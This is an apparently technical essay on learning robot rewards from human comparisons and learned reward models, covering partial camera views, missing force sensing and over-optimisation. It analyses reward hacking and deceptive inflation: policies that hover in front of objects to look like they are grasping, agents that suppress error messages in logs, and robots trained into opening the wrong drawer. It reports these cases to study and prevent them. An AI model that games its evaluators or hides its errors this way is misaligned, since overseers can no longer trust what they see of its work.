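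The reward model also tends to err in one direction, typically giving too much credit when a lid hits a bowl or a product lands in the wrong basket. Training on more attempts won't average this error out if the same kind of movement produces it each time.

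## Judging from camera views that hide what matters

A reward model can agree with people perfectly and still reward the wrong behaviour, if the people judged from a view that misled them. This happened in 2017, when researchers tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp objects. OpenAI reports that the hand instead learned to get in front of the object, where it looked to the evaluators as if it had taken hold. Nobody has to answer carelessly for this to happen. The likely steps are these:

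1. Early in training the hand moves more or less at random, and in some clips it passes in front of the object. On the screen the fingers overlap the object, so a person prefers that clip to one in which the hand is off to the side.
2. The reward model learns to score positions between the camera and the object highly, and the policy moves the hand there more often.
3. If a real grasp occurs, it looks the same as a false one. People call the two clips equal or pick either, so the reward model gives them about the same score.
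4. The policy settles on whichever is easier to repeat. A real grasp needs the right depth and firm contact, and it can knock the object away. A false one only has to line up with the camera.

New comparisons would have corrected the Pong agent that never tried to win a point, but they don't help here because every new clip comes from the same camera. An ensemble of reward models doesn't help either, since all of them learn from the same mistaken answers. People can choose "can't tell", but they do so only if they suspect that something is hidden.

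The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge, so a hand hovering well in front of the object no longer looked like one touching it. OpenAI says only that this addressed "this particular problem". The lines don't show whether the fingers grip firmly enough to lift anything, and someone had to notice the problem before anyone could design a visual cue to fix it. Lines are easy to add in a simulator, but a real kitchen would need a second camera or a depth sensor.

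### Behaviour that looks better than it is

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out a general theory of such failures. Let $\tau$ be everything that happened in an attempt, including what the camera missed, and let $G(\tau)$ be its true total reward. The viewer gets only an observation $o$, such as a video, and has to guess what lies behind it. If $B(\tau'\mid o)$ is the probability that the viewer gives to $\tau'$ after watching $o$, the attempt seems to be worth

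$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau'\mid o)\, G(\tau')$$

The viewer then chooses between attempts according to the Bradley–Terry model, with $G_{\text{obs}}$ in place of the true reward. A reward model fitted on the assumption that the viewer sees everything will therefore learn $G_{\text{obs}}$, however many comparisons are collected. Training then favours the policy whose attempts look best on average.

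Suppose holding a cup is worth 10 points and a robot has three options. It can grasp the cup with its hand blocking the view, which works 80% of the time and otherwise visibly knocks the cup over, scoring 0 points. It can hover in front of the cup without touching it. Or it can grasp the cup the same way and then lift it to the camera, which loses 2 points for the extra time whenever the grasp works.

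A successful grasp hidden from the camera looks the same as a hovering hand. A trusting viewer thinks the robot has a 90% chance of holding the cup, and so values either clip at 9. A sceptical viewer puts the chance at 30% and values either clip at 3.

| Behaviour | True average | Average as it looks to the trusting viewer | Average as it looks to the sceptical viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp out of sight | 8.0 | 7.2 | 2.4 |
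| Hover in front of the cup | 0 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| Grasp, then show the cup | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

The trusting viewer's answers train the robot to hover, which achieves nothing, while the sceptical viewer's answers train it to waste time showing the cup. No level of trust in between leads to the best behaviour, because hovering always looks as good as a successful hidden grasp and never knocks the cup over.

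Lang and colleagues call the first effect deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. To define them, they measure how far a viewer overestimates or underestimates an attempt:

$$E^{+} = \max(0,\ G_{\text{obs}} - G), \qquad E^{-} = \max(0,\ G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to another policy, if the viewer's average overestimate of its reward, $E^{+}$, is higher and it also looks better to the viewer. Hovering raises the trusting viewer's average overestimate from 0 to 9. A policy shows overjustification if the viewer's average underestimate, $E^{-}$, and the policy's true reward are both lower. Showing the cup cuts the sceptical viewer's average underestimate from 5.6 to 0, but it also lowers the average true reward from 8 to 6.4.

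Lang and colleagues proved that at least one of the two must appear whenever the best-looking policy is not truly the best and the truly best policy is not the best-looking. Their short proof assumes that the same situation always produces the same observation. By definition, $G_{\text{obs}} - G = E^{+} - E^{-}$. Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers the average of $G$, so the average of $E^{+}$ must rise or the average of $E^{-}$ must fall.

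"Deceptive" describes the effect on the viewer and implies no intention. Lang and colleagues extend the argument to inverse preference learning and direct preference optimisation, which need no separate reward model, so it also applies to a VLA that trains directly on people's comparisons of videos.

*RLHS* (2025) argues that the same kind of failure arises wherever the evaluator is significantly uncertain, including about the future. A video may clearly show that a robot left a glass near the edge of a table, but not whether someone will knock it off an hour later.

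### Modelling what the viewer believes

If the trouble comes from assuming that people see everything, one remedy is to put their beliefs into the fitting procedure. Call the unknown value of a hidden grasp $x$ and that of hovering $y$. Once the scale is fixed, the trusting viewer's answers imply

$$0.9\,x + 0.1\,y = 9$$

The true values, $x = 10$ and $y = 0$, satisfy this equation, but so do $x = 0$ and $y = 90$, which would make hovering the robot's best action. More answers about the same view only confirm the equation. Lang and colleagues call the remaining uncertainty about the reward the ambiguity. They proved that even unlimited answers and a perfect model of the viewer's beliefs cannot rule out changes to the reward that average to zero under those beliefs for every observation. In this example, assuming that a held cup is worth the same whether or not the camera shows it would remove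 the ambiguity, because visible grasps would then fix $x$ at 10.

They tried the remedy on two small examples in which an agent installs software and a person reads only the log. In one, the agent can suppress error messages. When the installation works half the time and the reader gives even odds that a silent log hides an error, suppressing the messages looks worth 4.5 points but is worth 3.0. Leaving them visible both looks and is worth 3.5, so ordinary fitting taught the agent to suppress them.

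In four settings of the two examples, ordinary fitting never led to the best policy, while modelling the reader's beliefs led to it in three. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors because some ambiguity remained. Some ambiguity also remained in one of the three successes, which Lang and colleagues attribute to luck. A program with known beliefs supplied all the answers, so the experiment supports modelling beliefs in principle but doesn't show that anyone could do it for real viewers.

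Real people's beliefs are hard to model because they differ from person to person, and nobody assigns probabilities to every possible state of a kitchen. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what people expect about the few features that matter to the reward, such as whether the robot is holding the cup. Small mistakes in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the reward if people's answers leave no ambiguity about it. But if some ambiguity remains, a reward that fits all the answers can lead to even worse behaviour than ignoring the fact that people see only part of the scene.

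When a restricted view is the only obstacle, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes the simpler precaution of fitting the reward model on exactly what the person saw. If the model also receives the hand's true position, it has to learn that hovering well short of the cup is good in order to predict the person's answers. If it receives only the images the person watched, it can learn that a hand around a cup is good, and it may then judge correctly if later given a better view. So far this benefit is theoretical.

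Some information is missing from the current image but was available earlier. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) points out that a reward model without memory can't distinguish situations that differ only in that missing information. Once a robot has closed the lid, a box with an egg in it looks like an empty one, but a model that remembers earlier frames could still tell them apart. Christiano and colleagues mentioned in 2017 that a reward could depend on the whole sequence of observations, though theirs did not.

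The most practical of Lang and colleagues' suggestions for robots may be to combine many cheap judgements from a partial view with a few expensive ones from people who have all the facts. Someone can walk over to the robot and check whether it is holding the cup. This would expose hovering at once, but the checks would have to be frequent enough to affect what the policy learns.

### What no camera records

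A better camera angle would have exposed the false grasp, but some quantities, such as motor torque, aren't visible from any angle. Christiano and colleagues dropped torque from their tasks for this reason. That was reasonable in a simulator, where high torque causes no wear. On a real arm, it heats the motors, strains the gears and can increase the force on whatever the gripper is holding.

Damage inside an object is just as hard to see. A peach may look perfect on video after the gripper has bruised it, and a plug may look fully inserted even with a bent pin. If a careful attempt and a forceful one look alike, people have no reason to prefer the careful one, and they may well prefer the forceful one if it is faster.

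*FD-VLA* (2026) notes that contact forces, slips and deformations are hard to infer from images and that VLAs have no direct access to them. According to *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks* (2026), success at tasks such as inserting a peg depends on friction, jamming and control of force as well as reaching the right position. Adding a force sensor is not enough, because a model that simply combines touch with vision often learns to rely on the images.

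*TacForeSight* (2026) finds that existing methods mainly give force and touch data to the policy as extra observations. These may help the policy finish the task, but if the reward doesn't depend on force, the policy has no incentive to be gentle once it can finish.

In *TaRL*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) use touch to compute the reward, and believe they are the first to do so with demonstrations of this kind. Their reward model has the same design as ReWiND's, but its input comes from a sensor on each of the gripper's two fingers instead of a camera. The sensors measure how their surfaces deform in three directions as the fingers press on an object. The labels also follow ReWiND, except that the training data include failed demonstrations, which are labeled 0 throughout.

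In a simulated gear-assembly task, the reward from a camera-based ReWiND model rose quickly but levelled off once the gripper reached the gear, while the touch-based reward kept rising until the gear was in place. Moving the objects to new positions also shrank the average gap between the camera-based model's scores for successes and failures from 0.5 to 0.1, even though the model had been trained on several positions. The touch-based reward still separated successes from failures well. The two rewards complement each other because a robot has to find an object before it can touch it, and using both made simulated training even faster.

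Adding the touch-based reward raised success at threading a nut from 34% to 56% in simulation. On a real arm, policies were trained on 180 recorded attempts per task, which a person had labelled as successes or failures. Adding the touch-based reward to these labels raised success at picking up a cube from 37% to 97%. It raised success at picking up a peg by 45 percentage points, but at inserting it by only 10. The real-arm tests didn't include a camera-based reward for comparison, so part of the gain may come from having any reward at every step, rather than from touch.

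TaRL still can't distinguish a gentle grip from a crushing one, because it divides every measurement in a sequence by the largest one before scoring. Readings of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 become 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and so do readings of 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0, although the second grip deforms the sensor five times as much. Wu and colleagues scale the readings so that the reward transfers between objects, and a model trained on placing boxes did help a robot learn to place cans. But the scaling also removes the information needed to avoid crushing a peach. The reward also doesn't cover motor heat or elbow collisions, and each task needs its own model.

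People could also judge force if a developer drew the fingertip readings onto the clip as a coloured bar, much as the white lines showed depth. Viewers would then need to know how much force is too much for a peach.

### When the reward model has the wrong view

Reward models that score video, like human viewers, have difficulty when the camera view hides what matters, and the visibility suite of RRM-Bench-1K measures this. Up to three cameras recorded each attempt, and annotators labelled each view by whether it showed enough to judge the task. Of the 1,117 videos, 715 showed enough, 374 showed part of what mattered and 28 showed too little. Liang and colleagues then compared each model's scores on 347 of the reduced views with its scores on a sufficient view of the same attempt. The robot's behaviour and the reference score were the same for both views.

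The measure is Macro-F1, the average of a model's F1 for detecting progress and its F1 for detecting lost progress. A program that always predicts progress scores 0.474 on the whole benchmark.

| Model | Macro-F1, sufficient view | Macro-F1, reduced view |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.618 | 0.557 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.588 | 0.561 |
| Robometer | 0.582 | 0.527 |
| RynnValue, 8 billion parameters | 0.570 | 0.441 |
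| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.559 | 0.491 |
| SOLE-R1 | 0.494 | 0.498 |

The reduced view lowered the result for 24 of 26 models. The results for the two exceptions, SOLE-R1 and one version of Large Reward Models, had little room to fall because neither model did well with the sufficient view.

In one recording, a robot opens a drawer, puts a bottle opener inside and closes the drawer. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the attempt a final score of 1.00 from the front camera's video and 0.04 from the wrist camera's. The wrist camera faced the front of the drawer and didn't show the bottle opener going in, so its score was too low. A policy trained on that score could learn to wave the bottle opener in front of the wrist camera before putting it away.

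When a view doesn't show enough to judge, a model should report that, but none of the tested interfaces allowed it. The specialised models always return a score. The general-purpose VLMs could presumably report that the drawer isn't visible, but the benchmark's prompts required a number or a choice between "closer" and "further". Their results therefore reflect the prompts as much as the models' abilities. The 2017 contractors, by contrast, could answer "can't tell".

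Forced answers are unreliable when the video hides the task. On 22 videos that showed nothing of the task, six of the seven VLMs still labelled 55% to 99% of intervals as progress when comparing neighbouring frames. When the VLMs received the whole video, their progress scores stayed nearly flat from start to finish. Flat scores are arguably correct for such videos, but the benchmark counts them as errors because the task was advancing out of sight.

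*ProgressLM* comes closest to a remedy because it can declare a question unanswerable, but it does so when a video doesn't match the reference demonstration rather than when a view is missing. Liang and colleagues also propose training models with some views missing, so that they become less confident when they have less evidence, and letting a model request another camera.

Extra cameras already help some models. SOLE-R1 and four versions of Robo-Dopamine have separate inputs for different cameras, and on attempts recorded by three cameras, the extra views raised their Macro-F1 by 0.048 to 0.101. All five did better with a reduced view as the main input plus two other cameras than with a sufficient view alone. Part of Robo-Dopamine's gain comes from using the model as its developers intended, because the single-camera test had to feed the same image into all three inputs.

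How a model combines the views also matters. Flora-Rewarder, which receives them as tiles in a single image, did not improve with several views. GPT-6.1 Sol did, rising from 0.635 to 0.727 on comparisons of neighbouring frames, where it also beat a majority vote over its three separate judgements. The vote worked better when the model scored whole videos. For all seven specialised models that accept several cameras, changing the main camera changed the predicted direction more often than running the same input twice did. A developer who moves a camera should therefore test the reward model again.

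### How much of the behaviour is visible?

The second of the six conditions was that people can see what matters. With robot foundation policies, people can see where objects end up, as long as some camera shows the decisive moment. They can't see force, heat, strain or damage inside an object, and adding cameras won't change that. Worn gears and bruised fruit still cost the robot's owner money, even if the reward leaves them out.

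Before collecting comparisons, a developer should list what matters about the task and check whether the clips show each item. Anything they don't show needs a sensor, an inspection by hand or a limit that doesn't depend on the learned reward. The 2017 system left "can't tell" answers out of its training data, but if they cluster around one moment of a task, the developer can use them to decide where to put the next camera.

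## How optimisation exploits errors in the reward

Developers usually test a reward model on existing attempts, but training changes which attempts the robot makes. High-scoring behaviour becomes more common, including behaviour that scores highly by mistake, so an error that affected few attempts in the test can affect many by the end of training. Over-optimisation means training so hard on a flawed reward model that the robot's score rises while its behaviour gets no closer to what people wanted, or while a specific failure becomes more common.

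### The best policy under a penalty

The usual protection is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The solution that GRAPE starts from for single actions has the same form for whole trajectories:

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy multiplies each trajectory's probability under the reference policy by $\exp(r(\tau)/\beta)$, and $Z$ again rescales the results. A smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. A trajectory that the reference policy never produces still has probability zero. The penalty therefore discourages behaviour the robot has never shown, but it does little to prevent mistakes that the robot already makes and the reward model scores well.

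Suppose a robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Before training, 17% of its attempts succeed, 14% open a different drawer, and 69% achieve very little. Opening a different drawer is a wrong-object failure, in which the robot performs the instructed action on an object the instruction did not name. The reward model gives 0.7 to both successes and wrong-object failures, and 0.2 to the rest. With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimum multiplies the first two shares by $e^{1.4} = 4.06$ and the last by $e^{0.4} = 1.49$. The products are 0.69, 0.57 and 1.03. Dividing them by their sum, 2.29, gives 30% successes, 25% wrong-object failures and 45% other failures.

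Wrong-object failures became more common without scoring higher than successes. They only had to score above the average attempt, which got 0.355. For weak optimisation this is a general rule. If $p(c)$ is the share of outcome $c$, then

$$\frac{d\log p(c)}{d(1/\beta)}\bigg|_{1/\beta = 0} = \mathbb E[r\mid c] - \mathbb E[r]$$

where both averages are over the reference policy's attempts. An outcome grows at first if its average reward is above the overall average, and shrinks if it is below.

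Small differences at the top of the scale also matter under strong optimisation. The table repeats the example with smaller values of $\beta$, and then with wrong-object failures scoring 0.75 instead of 0.7.

| $\beta$ | Successes, equal scores | Wrong-object failures, equal scores | Successes, wrong object scores 0.75 | Wrong-object failures, wrong object scores 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 17% | 14% | 17% | 14% |
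| 0.5 | 30% | 25% | 29% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 54% | 44% | 42% | 57% |
| 0.02 | 55% | 45% | 9% | 91% |

When the scores are equal, success keeps rising until the ordinary failures are gone, but with a gap of 0.05 it rises to over 40% and then collapses. A developer who stopped at $\beta = 0.5$ would see almost the same success rate in both cases.

### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a simulated robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The robot used a diffusion policy, a network that turns random numbers into short sequences of movements. The policy was trained only for this task and was not a VLA. Its reward was Robometer's estimate, from eight frames of video, of the probability that the task was done.

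The simulator recorded how far each drawer moved, so the researchers could measure outcomes independently of Robometer. An attempt counted as a success if it opened the middle drawer by at least 54 millimetres. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if it opened the upper drawer by more than 20 millimetres beyond its starting position. As a control, the researchers repeated the training using the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened as the reward.

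The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows the average changes after training, in percentage points.

| Reward | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, with its developers' own training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's measure | +13.9 | +1.6 |

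Successes and wrong-object failures both increased in all five training runs with Robometer. The control had the same starting policy, training method and number of attempts, so its difference from these runs comes from the reward.

The recipe from Robometer's developers rewards progress at every step and ends an attempt once the model's success probability passes 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, 89% of wrong-object failures passed that threshold, as did 73% of real successes. The developers had found this kind of mistake in RoboReward, but Robometer evidently makes it too.

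Luo and colleagues also trained a second starting policy and compared its attempts from the same initial conditions before and after training. Across five runs, 302 ordinary failures became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. Training mostly turned attempts that achieved little into ones that achieved something, whether or not it was what the instruction asked for.

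They then ran the policies from the first starting point on a physical Franka arm with a matching cabinet, without further training. In 120 trials per condition, wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer, and to 10.0% after training with the simulator's measure. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the simulator's measure. The 95% interval for the gap in wrong-object failures between the two rewards is about 4 to 25 percentage points, so the trials on the real arm are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

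### Why the usual checks found nothing

Before training, a developer would check whether the reward model separates successes from failures. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5, and Robometer's AUROC on the starting policy's attempts was 0.850, which looks good.

That figure is a weighted average over the two kinds of failure:

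$$A = \lambda A_{\text{wrong object}} + (1-\lambda)A_{\text{other}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. There were 72 of these among 424 failures, so $\lambda$ is 0.17. Robometer separated successes from other failures with an AUROC of 0.914, but from wrong-object failures with only 0.539. The average is 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.85. Even if every wrong-object failure had scored above every success, the overall figure would still have been 0.76.

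A developer would check the success rate during training, and it rose. It rose somewhat more when training used the simulator's measure, but a developer who needs a learned reward usually has no such run to compare with.

To find out why Robometer confused the drawers, the researchers rescored the same videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", nearly all scores fell close to zero. With "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75 and those that opened the top one averaged 0.60. Robometer's score therefore depends on the kind of task but hardly on which drawer the instruction names. This may be partly because its constructed pairs of right and wrong instructions contrast different tasks. Luo and colleagues recommend adding training examples in which a robot performs the same action on another object in the scene.

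### Predicting the failure before training

The rule for weak optimisation requires only attempts by the starting policy and their scores, so Luo and colleagues could test it in advance. They used a second simulated task, in which an arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block. A decoy, either blue or a slightly different red, sat next to the red cube.

The starting policy chose a cube mostly by its position. When it stacked the decoy, it usually did so instead of stacking the target, so the score for a decoy stack had to be compared with the score for a target stack, not with the average attempt's score. When the cubes had similar colours, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second of the two positions, whichever cube that was. The researchers therefore predicted that training would increase wrong-object stacks only if the near-red decoy was in that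 position.

| Arrangement | Prediction | Wrong-object stacks before training | After training with Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-red decoy in the second position | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Target in the second position, near-red decoy in the first | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Target in the first position, training with near-red and blue decoys | No increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were right. The policy chose one position for both decoys, so in the third arrangement Robometer's ability to distinguish the blue cube from the target outweighed its preference for the second position.

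Swapping the two similar cubes turned the failure into a success rate of 88%. A developer who tested only the favourable arrangement might have concluded that Robometer could tell the cubes apart.

The researchers turned the rule into a check that takes one round of attempts by the starting policy. A person or a simulator labels the outcome of each attempt, and the reward model scores the attempt. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace, the developer should expect training to make them more common. The check took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 in one training run. It was right in all nine studies where they used it, and in seven of them they made the prediction before training.

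The reweighting check predicts the direction of a change better than its size. For the drawer task, reweighting the starting policy's attempts predicted a rise of 7.2 percentage points in wrong-object failures, while the actual rise averaged 10.2 points across the eight training runs, including three repeats. Reweighting can't account for behaviour that first appears during training. The check also depends on somebody naming the failure beforehand. If the researchers had labelled attempts only as successes or failures, they would have had only the overall AUROC, which was misleading.

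### Putting the other objects back

Stronger penalties would not solve the problem, because wrong-object failures increased steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point. Stopping early would reduce these failures but also reduce successes. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the real instruction made the problem worse, because the difference usually ranked wrong-object failures above successes.

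The remedy that worked was to change the images Robometer receives. After each simulated attempt, a program restores the saved state for each of the eight frames, returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, and renders the frame again, leaving the robot and the named object where they were. If the robot wrongly opened the upper drawer, Robometer receives images in which that drawer never moved. The average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the overall average of 0.27.

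Training on this re-rendered reward raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 percentage points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, which was similar to the effect of training on the simulator's measure. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, it raised success from 19% to 82% and eliminated wrong-object stacks. On the physical arm, 10.8% of trials ended in a wrong-object failure, compared with 24.2% under the original reward, and success was about the same. Re-rendering the images without resetting the objects did not help, so the improvement came from the resetting.

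The method needs no human labels, but it needs a simulator for training. The program also has to identify which objects the instruction covers, which is simple for "open the middle drawer" but less so for "tidy the kitchen". More seriously, resetting the scene hides side effects. If the arm knocks over a glass while reaching for the drawer, the glass stands upright again in the images that Robometer scores. A developer using this repair would need a separate penalty for damage.

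Such a penalty can also be too crude. The researchers tried setting the reward to zero whenever an unnamed object moved by more than a millimetre. The starting policy had succeeded in 88 of 512 attempts, but in 85 of those successes it had also moved another drawer at least that far. Training under this rule reduced the number of successes to 25.

### When true performance falls

In the classical form of over-optimisation, true performance rises and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, then optimised against the smaller models while tracking the large model's score as the true score.

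They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The true score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the reward model. In the first formula, the true score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The decline is more gradual under reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues expect that the term with $b$ mostly reflects answers unlike those in the comparisons. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may go on favouring length after it has stopped being useful.

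Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better true scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training earlier and did not raise the curve of true scores, though this result may depend on the training settings.

The problem also occurs without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also describes methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the true score. The same caution may therefore apply to VLAs trained with similar losses, even though there is no learned score to monitor.

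A robot can also collect more reward without making real progress. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated arm to fit a nut in an assembly task, and a VLM classified each attempt as a success or failure when it ended. The reward rose during training, but the arm did not complete the task in any of five runs. The VLM often classified an attempt as a success once the arm had picked up the nut, so the policy could earn the reward without learning the rest of the task.

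Demo2Reward tries to fix this by rewriting the instruction given to the VLM. A second VLM proposes new wordings, and a program tests them on a few demonstrations, cutting each one short at every point to produce examples of unfinished attempts. The program selects mainly for wordings that avoid false reports of success. On a task that involved moving a can, the best wording reduced the share of unfinished clips that the VLM classified as successful from 26.1% to zero. It also made the VLM miss 31.2% of real successes, which may be acceptable because missed successes slow learning, whereas false ones teach the wrong behaviour.

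Policies trained with the new instructions succeeded more often, by up to 40% on the simulated tasks. On a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot, success after about 100 attempts was 20% higher than with the original instruction and similar to success with a hand-written success test. But the instruction stays fixed once training begins, and the demonstrations used to test it were all heading towards success, so they would not reveal whether some new kind of failure would also count as success under the new wording.

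The drawer task shows the same kind of failure. Luo and colleagues also ran a version that restricted training to choosing among 24 fixed sets of random numbers for the policy to start from. In one run, Robometer's average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79, but successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. The highest-scoring choices led to the wrong drawer, as in the last two columns of the example table. Monitoring the success rate would have caught this failure, but not the milder one.

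### Training a new agent on an old reward

A reward model that worked well for the agent trained alongside it may still fail with another agent. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by freezing the finished reward model and using it to train a new agent from random weights. The comparisons came from a program that had access to the true reward.

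In one experiment, a simulated two-legged runner learned from a fixed number of comparisons while the researchers varied how much it practised between rounds of questions. More practice made the original agent better, but new agents trained on its reward model did worse. With eight million steps of practice, most of the compared clips showed good running, while with one million they covered bad, middling and good running more evenly. The reward model trained on the eight-million-step clips probably learned to distinguish good running from slightly better running, but learned little about how a beginner should improve.

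In a simpler experiment, agents earned reward for staying in one of two connected rooms. The original agent rarely visited the other room, so few comparisons covered it, and the fitted reward model sometimes gave arbitrary high scores to places there. The original agent stayed in the rewarded room and did well, but some new agents found those places and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five reward models removed the failure because their errors differed and partly cancelled out. Averaging would not help with the drawers, where Robometer and RoboReward made the same mistake.

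McKinney and colleagues used simple environments with known rewards, and the amount of practice made no significant difference in the small grid worlds. The finding still matters for general-purpose robot reward models, which are meant to train policies that the reward models' developers have never seen. Training one policy well is limited evidence that a reward model will train the next one well, especially if the next one starts out weaker or explores more widely.

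### Frozen rewards and fresh comparisons

The most direct comparison of frozen and updated reward models comes from Atari games. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games using demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons, most of them collected during training. They then froze the reward model from the most successful run on each game and trained a new agent on it.

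A new agent trained on a finished reward model did not do significantly better on any game than agents whose reward model kept learning, even though a reward model that is accurate from the start should make learning easier. On Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, because it found ways to raise the predicted reward that lowered the real score. When comparisons continued during training, the researchers saw only temporary drops in score. Once an exploit became common, it appeared in the clips sent for comparison and was marked as bad, which changed the reward model. Most of these judgements came from a program, so the result shows what fresh comparisons can do when the judgements are reliable. This result and the 2017 Pong agent, which stopped trying to score when all its comparisons came early, make a good case for collecting comparisons throughout training.

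Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, the true score becomes

$$R_k(d) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

Each doubling of the number of rounds therefore adds about $0.69\,b\,d$. This is a calculation rather than an experiment, and it assumes $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round.

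The alternative is to collect many more comparisons before training, but this has rapidly diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the gain from training depends on the number of comparisons $M$ and the permitted KL divergence $K$. They found that it grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

If the policy is allowed to move as far as the data support, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$ and raises the gain only about 1.4 times. The formula closely fitted the accompanying experiments with language models, but it has not been tested on robots. The proof assumes that the pairs are chosen without knowing which answers are good. Fresh comparisons don't have this restriction, because the policy's progress determines which behaviour people judge.

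For a robot, labelling time depends on what people have to watch. At the 2017 contractors' pace, 6,800 comparisons of short clips take 6 to 9.5 hours. If comparing two full robot attempts takes a minute, 500 comparisons take more than 8 hours. But the final image shows whether a drawer is open, so labelling that outcome may take only 5 seconds. At that speed, one person could label all 5,040 attempts of a drawer training run in 7 hours.

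A sample of attempts would usually be enough to find a failure. When 14% of attempts are wrong-object failures, 20 random attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one. Measuring whether the failure is becoming more common takes more attempts. With 200 labelled attempts before training and 200 after, the margin of error on the change is about eight percentage points, which is small enough to detect a rise of eleven points. If a failure occurs once in 100 attempts, it takes about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

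To correct the reward model, people also have to compare successes with wrong-object failures. At the start of the drawer training, about one random pair in 20 contains one of each. By the end, when both outcomes are near 25%, about one in seven does. The policy's mistake thus makes these informative pairs more common. A developer could speed up the correction by choosing pairs of attempts that both score highly but end differently.

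An experiment by Luo and colleagues suggests that a few hundred judgements can noticeably improve training. They trained a small classifier to recognise success from 384 labelled attempts, many of them by policies already trained on learned rewards. Using the classifier as the only reward raised the second starting policy's success by 15.8 percentage points without increasing wrong-object failures. Robometer had raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. Multiplying the two rewards worked no better than using the classifier alone. The labels came from the simulator, but a person could have provided them by watching the videos, which would have taken about two hours at 20 seconds each. However, the classifier works only for this task, and it too was frozen during the final training.

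Fresh human answers can't correct a fault that the camera hides, and they sometimes introduce new faults. Ibarz and colleagues found that people tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a particular direction. With the resulting reward model, the agent got stuck repeating fruitless movements. On Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, human answers worked clearly worse than answers generated by a program.

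### Do judgements keep pace with the policy?

The fifth of the six conditions was that new judgements keep pace with the changing policy. Some ways of training robot foundation policies still meet it. In freeform preference learning, people can compare the policy's new attempts after each round, and in RECAP people label them. A general-purpose reward model used as released does not meet the condition, because its weights stay fixed while the policy learns. Its training data may include a million trajectories, but none of them show what this policy will do after a few thousand attempts to raise the model's score.

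This condition is easier to restore than human judgement of every training pair or a view of hidden forces. With a real robot, someone is often there to reset the scene and can record which object the robot moved. The risk is greater in simulation, where thousands of attempts can run with nobody watching. There, a developer should pause training at intervals, have a person label a random sample of attempts by type of failure, and stop if any type is becoming more common, even if the success rate is also rising. The developer can then use the labelled attempts in the reward model's next round of training.

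## Preventing physical harm during training and use

People can mark a failure as bad only after the robot has produced it. Failures in the 2017 simulations caused no physical harm, but on hardware a failure may damage the robot or burn someone before anyone compares the clips.

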